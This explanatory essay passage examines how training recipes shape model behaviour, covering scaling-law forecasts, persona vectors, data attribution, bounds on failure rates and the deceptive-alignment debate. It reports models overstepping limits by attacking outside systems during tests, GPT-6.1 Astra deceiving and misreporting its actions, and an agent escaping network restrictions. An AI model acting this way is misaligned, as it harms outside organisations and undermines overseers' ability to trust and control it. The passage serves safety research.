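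Post-training, which turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, is another likely source of similarity. Developers reward similar qualities, such as clear and polite answers, which could lead their models to choose the same safe response even if the pre-trained versions varied more. Shared benchmarks may also make models more similar, because developers who keep whatever raises the same scores may select similar data and methods. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and synthetic data as possible explanations, but did not test either.

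Comparing released models cannot separate these causes. To do that, researchers would have to train models that share one ingredient but not the others, as Tang and colleagues did for subliminal learning, and repeat each recipe with several seeds. Post-training would be the better explanation if models with the same post-training but separate data gave similar answers, while models with the same data but different post-training did not.

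### Unauthorised actions during tests

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each took unauthorised actions against outside systems during tests. OpenAI concluded in an August report that its own agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

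Similar training is one possible explanation for similar incidents involving models from different developers. If developers reward models for completing difficult tasks and rarely penalise them for exceeding the limits of an assignment, models from separate runs could all learn to pursue a goal beyond what the testers intended. The incidents would then be evidence about a feature that the training procedures share.

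Models from different developers may also behave alike because their test set-ups are similar. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the model's task is to attack a target, and a configuration error can give it access to real systems. Models with very different tendencies might then cause similar incidents, especially if they mistook a real system for part of the exercise.

Finding the behaviour in models from several developers doesn't establish that it follows from the training procedure rather than the particular run. If every developer's procedure produced a model capable of such behaviour in half its runs, four independent runs would all do so one time in 16. Developers also test many models, and a list of incidents leaves out the tests in which nothing went wrong, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is.

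Comparing models on the same test is fairer. In September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, reported tests of two OpenAI models on simulated targets. GPT-6 Astra, tested before release with some safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference suggests that the model matters as well as the test. But each model is a single training run, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from the training procedure or from chance. Both models also come from one developer, so we don't know whether other developers' models would behave similarly.

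## Predicting a model's behaviour from how it was trained

Before a long training run starts, a developer knows the training procedure and can study the smaller or older models it has already trained. It can use both to forecast the finished model's loss very accurately and its benchmark scores less accurately, but for some abilities it can give only a probability. Forecasts of a model's goals still rest mostly on argument.

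### Loss

A scaling law describes how loss falls as developers spend more compute, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps of training. A common form is:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is the compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α come from fitting the curve to small runs. Suppose three runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, reach losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34. The improvement shrank by a fifth, from 0.20 to 0.16. Under this law it will shrink by a fifth again, to 0.128, so a fourth run with ten times more compute again should reach about 2.21.

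The Marin project, which trains open language models, registered a forecast of this kind before training the largest model in its Delphi series, so it could not adjust the law afterwards. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, using 300 times as much compute as the forecast was based on.

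The course of training is also predictable. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling with Collapse* that the loss curves of different-sized models in a family nearly coincide after a simple rescaling. A developer could notice early that a run departs from the shared curve by comparing the two during training. The two failed runs in PolyPythias, for instance, had spikes in their loss.

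Other differences between runs hardly affect the loss, because it averages over so many tokens. For example, an accurate loss forecast would not have shown which of the partly reinitialised Qwen2.5 models would relearn the multiple-choice test.

### Benchmark scores

Lower loss usually goes with higher benchmark scores, but the relationship is often irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, performance worsened with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

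Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers measure performance. Lourie and colleagues compared models pre-trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. At the same loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better at a question-answering task, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead.

They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had tested, and highlighted three on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one group's scores rose and fell with scale while the other's improved steadily. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, one group's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show a trend.

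Other results are more encouraging. Krajewski et al. (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the training budget of the models used to make the forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network outperformed a standard type of scaling law by 44% on average.

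Forecasting is hardest when every small model scores close to zero. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solve only about 0.5–2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, so their scores contain almost no trend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models measured amounts of help. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. They then fit one curve to the scores at every level of help. Leaving out the terms that set its upper and lower limits, the curve is:

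accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of the compute, H is the amount of help, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose β₁ = 2, β₂ = 8 and β₃ = −46. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs scores 0.2% without help and 12% at H = 0.5. A model trained with 10²² FLOPs scores 12% without help. Half a unit of help therefore raises the score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, and researchers can use the scores of small models with help to predict how larger models will do without it.

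Van Adrichem and colleagues used only models trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs or less to forecast the GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points. The forecast from a standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks they evaluated, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without.

Repeating the small runs with different seeds made the predictions much more accurate. The average error on GSM8K over nine sets of training models was 3.3 points with several seeds at most levels of compute, and 10.2 points with only the original seed at each level. When a curve is based on a few small models, a lucky or unlucky run can easily look like part of the trend. The predicted model was itself a single run, so some of the remaining error may reflect chance variation in that run.

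A developer may care more about what a given amount of compute can achieve than about one model's score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 results to fit curves to the upper range of scores at each level of compute, so a model trained with an average recipe would fall below the curve. These curves stayed mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where the attainable score kept rising.

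When an ability is bimodal across seeds, a forecaster can give only the probability that a run will acquire it, and estimating that probability takes many runs. If four of ten small runs succeed, the estimate is 40% with a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

### Forecasting from the fine-tuning data

Scaling laws say little about character traits, such as a tendency to flatter users. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed forecasting changes in these traits from the fine-tuning data, using what they called persona vectors. The method works like this:

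1. Ask the model to answer questions under instructions that encourage a trait, and again under instructions that discourage it.
2. Subtract the average activations of the second set of answers from those of the first. The result is the persona vector, v.
3. For each fine-tuning prompt x, record the model's activations on the training answer y and on the answer y′ that the model would have given itself.
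4. Measure how far the training answers lie from the model's own answers in the direction of v, and average over the data set.

As a formula, the forecast is:

ΔP = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v/|v|

where a(x, y) stands for the activations. Suppose there are only two activations and v is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the training answers average (2, 3) and the model's own answers average (1, 1), the difference is (1, 2), and ΔP is (1 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5, or 2.2. A positive value suggests that fine-tuning will strengthen the trait.

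Chen and colleagues tested persona vectors for malice, sycophancy and making up facts on a Qwen model and a Llama model. After they fine-tuned the models on various data sets, the shift in a model's activations along a persona vector correlated with the strength of the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. The forecast made from the data before training also closely tracked the later change.

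These correlations compare data sets, so they don't measure how much the trait varies between fine-tuning runs that use the same data but different seeds. The regressions by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues have the same limitation.

An average over a data set can also hide a small but influential part of it. If 2% of examples have a projection of 5 and the rest have 0, ΔP is only 0.1. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples reversed most of what the model had learned in midtraining. A developer would therefore need to check the individual projections as well as their average.

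The persona-vector forecast uses the weights of the specific model a developer is about to fine-tune. Subliminal learning shows that these weights can matter, since the same lists of numbers strongly affect one student model and barely affect another from a different pre-training run. A description of the training recipe and data would not be enough to predict this difference.

### Tracing behaviour to individual examples

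Data attribution is the attempt to identify which training examples caused a behaviour. The most direct test is to retrain the model without an example and see what changes, but retraining on the same data would also produce a different model.

Suppose the measured behaviour has a standard deviation of σ between runs, and removing an example changes its average by δ. With n runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For δ to be at least twice this standard error, n must be at least:

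8σ²/δ²

If σ is 5 percentage points and one example changes the average by 0.05 points, the experiment needs 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. If removing 100 similar examples changes the average by 5 points, eight runs of each kind are enough. Researchers can therefore test the effect of a whole category of data directly, but they can rarely do this for a single document.

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For a behaviour f, a training example z with loss ℓ, and N training examples in total, the estimated effect of removing z is:

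(1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradients ∇f and ∇ℓ measure how the behaviour and the example's loss change with each weight, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss. The original derivation assumes that training reaches a single best set of weights. This assumption fails even for the earlier model with two weights and one training example, where the loss is flat in one direction, so H has no inverse. Adding weight decay gives the loss a single minimum and makes H invertible.

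In 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues addressed the randomness of training with distributional training data attribution, which estimates how a change in the data would alter the distribution of results across runs. Removing some examples might leave the average unchanged but increase the spread. For a bimodal ability, removing them might raise the chance of success from 40% to 45%. The team also showed that influence functions can approximate such changes without assuming a single best solution. This kind of attribution describes how the data affect the procedure, so it can't fully explain why one run turned out differently from another.

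### How many runs an assurance needs

Suppose a developer trains n models with the same recipe and none of them shows a dangerous trait. If the recipe produces the trait in a fraction f of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that still gives this result a probability of at least 5% is the 95% upper bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the recipe's failure rate |
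|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five successful runs are therefore compatible with a recipe that fails almost half the time. The formula also assumes that the test always detects the trait. If the test detects the trait in only half of the models that have it, each bound in the table doubles, capped at 100%. After ten clean runs, the failure rate could then still be as high as 52%.

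Testing a single model many times takes much less compute, but it measures only that model's failure rate, not how often the recipe produces models that fail. If a model completes 1,000 independent tasks without breaking a rule, the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate per task. Suppose that 70% of a recipe's runs produce models that never break the rule, and 30% produce models that break it in a tenth of tasks. A model that never breaks the rule will pass all 1,000 tests, but the next run still has a 30% chance of producing one that breaks it in a tenth of tasks.

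Tests of a model are the relevant evidence for a developer deciding whether to release it. All copies have the same weights, so it doesn't matter how often the training procedure would have produced a worse model. The developer needs to know what the procedure tends to produce when it wants to rely on tests of an earlier model or has to decide whether to start a training run.

Even for a single model, the bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests around these failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Repeating the original tests more times would have narrowed the statistical uncertainty but might never have revealed the failures.

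### The argument about deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model would make this kind of testing much less informative. It would have a long-term goal of its own and understand that training changes models that perform badly, so it would behave as its developers wanted during training in order to keep its goal and be deployed. If such a model passed every test, the detection rate in the calculation above would be zero, and no number of clean runs would put an upper bound on how often the recipe produces one.

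In a 2022 talk, Evan Hubinger argued that deceptive alignment was likely whether path dependence was high or low. He compared deceptively aligned models with internally aligned and corrigibly aligned ones. In an internally aligned model, the training objective itself has become the model's goal. A corrigibly aligned model has a goal that refers to the training objective as the model understands it, so the goal improves as that understanding improves.

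If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on which change training makes first. Hubinger expects a model to start with a proxy, a rough approximation of the intended goal. Refining the proxy improves performance less and less as it nears that goal, while learning more about the world, including the training process, keeps improving performance for longer. The model may therefore learn how it is being trained before its proxy is accurate.

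At that point, making the model's proxy goal long-term could be enough for the model to perform as well as it can, because it would then pursue the training objective as a means to that goal. Internal and corrigible alignment both require many small corrections with shrinking benefits. Hubinger therefore thinks deception takes fewer changes, each with a larger benefit, though corrigible alignment seems more attainable to him than internal alignment.

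If path dependence is low, the order of learning doesn't matter, and training ends with whichever solution its inductive bias favours. Hubinger argues that a bias towards simplicity favours deceptive models, because almost any long-term goal can motivate a model to cooperate during training, whereas an internally aligned model needs one specific goal. A bias towards speed would favour aligned models, because a deceptive model has to work out each time why it should cooperate. But he doubts that developers could strengthen this bias without making their models less capable.

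In 2023, David Wheaton disputed the expected order of development. During pre-training, a language model learns a lot about what people want before it has any long-term goals. Wheaton argues that later training can therefore direct the model towards the intended goal first, and that an aligned model has no reason to start deceiving anyone. Pre-training text also contains a lot about how developers train language models, so knowledge of training may arrive early too. If it does, the disagreement is about whether long-term goals appear before or after the model adopts the intended goal. The order matters only if what a model learns early survives later training.

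Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 to counting arguments, which infer that deception is likely because so many possible goals would lead to it. They argued that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise, since far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed. Yet trained networks usually do succeed. Hubinger replied that a sound counting argument has to give more weight to functions that a network can express simply, and that a count weighted this way does predict generalisation.

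The sampling theory discussed earlier helps clarify this exchange. Suppose one aligned solution has a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰, and 1,024 deceptive solutions each have a prior probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. The combined probability of the deceptive solutions is 2⁻³⁰, so the aligned one is still 1,024 times as likely. If each deceptive solution were as probable as the aligned one, deception would be 1,024 times as likely. The number of solutions is therefore not enough to determine which outcome is more likely. That also requires an estimate of their volumes, which nobody knows how to measure for the goals of a large model.

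Belrose and Pope's comparison shows that an unweighted count is unreliable, but a deceptively aligned model could also score well on held-out data, so a good score doesn't rule out deceptive alignment. The bracket networks trained by Li and colleagues provide a simple example, in which two rules agree throughout training and on similar test data but disagree on other inputs.

Path dependence also affects what developers could do about deception. If it is high, a small early intervention could steer the model towards a better outcome. If it is low, later training could undo an early intervention, so developers would have to change what training favours in the end. Some training procedures may also be more path-dependent than others, and developers could take this into account when choosing one.

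High path dependence would make results less consistent between laboratories. Suppose five laboratories use similar procedures and each has an independent 20% chance of producing a deceptive model. The chance that at least one model is deceptive is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If small differences between procedures don't matter and all five laboratories get the same outcome, that chance is 20%, but if one model is deceptive, they all are. When outcomes are shared, a reliable finding about one laboratory's model would apply to the others, whereas with independent outcomes each laboratory would have to check its own.

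The experiments on repeated training don't settle how likely deception is. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that maze agents trained with the same recipe can prefer different objects, so a simple agent's goals can depend on the run. But these agents didn't understand their training and had nothing to gain from misleading anyone.

### Safety decisions at OpenAI in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (Digital Trends) reports that the model had become less likely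 to give up before finishing a task, and that OpenAI found it difficult to balance this persistence against staying within limits.

OpenAI needed only evidence about the model itself to decide not to release it. It also planned to investigate what had caused the problem, which is partly a question about the training procedure. Rewarding persistence might produce overstepping in nearly every run, or this run might have turned out unusually badly. OpenAI could find out by repeating the relevant stage of training several times from the same weights, with and without the suspected reward. With only three runs of each, any statistical test would be weak, as in the reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier.

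A separate incident shows why developers can't wait until a model is finished to assess its behaviour. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent other than GPT-6.1 Astra got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

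*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as something to work towards.

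A safety case for training has to cover a model that will keep changing. Tests of the latest checkpoint can support it, but some runs keep changing their out-of-distribution behaviour late in training, as Qin and colleagues found with grammar. The claims in such a case therefore need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | What it concerns | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The current checkpoint stays within its limits | The model | Many varied tests of that checkpoint |
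| Further training will not make it worse | The recipe, starting from these weights | Repeated continuations, or earlier runs with a similar recipe |
| The next model will also be safe | The recipe | Several independent runs |
| The model cannot reach the internet | The containment | Attempts by people and strong models to break out |

A Chinese press account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in more detail. Developers should check training data and graders, which are part of the training procedure, for flaws that could reward bad behaviour. They should also secure the environment and monitor what the model does, and training should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. A member of another team writes a dissenting report on the safety case, and each senior leader who reviews it can veto the run.

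Containment and monitoring are useful partly because they don't require predicting the model's goals. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it relies more heavily on them during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release.

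In August, OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered evidence about it from smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). As with the GSM8K forecasts, there is no trend to extrapolate if the smaller models never misbehave in a certain way. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints might help developers predict and control behaviour such as reward hacking, but they have not tested this.

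The guidelines also cover investigations after serious incidents. For these, they recommend ablation experiments, which remove a suspected cause, and resampling experiments. Repetition matters here too, because if a single retrained model behaves better after a change to the recipe, the improvement may be due to the change or to chance.
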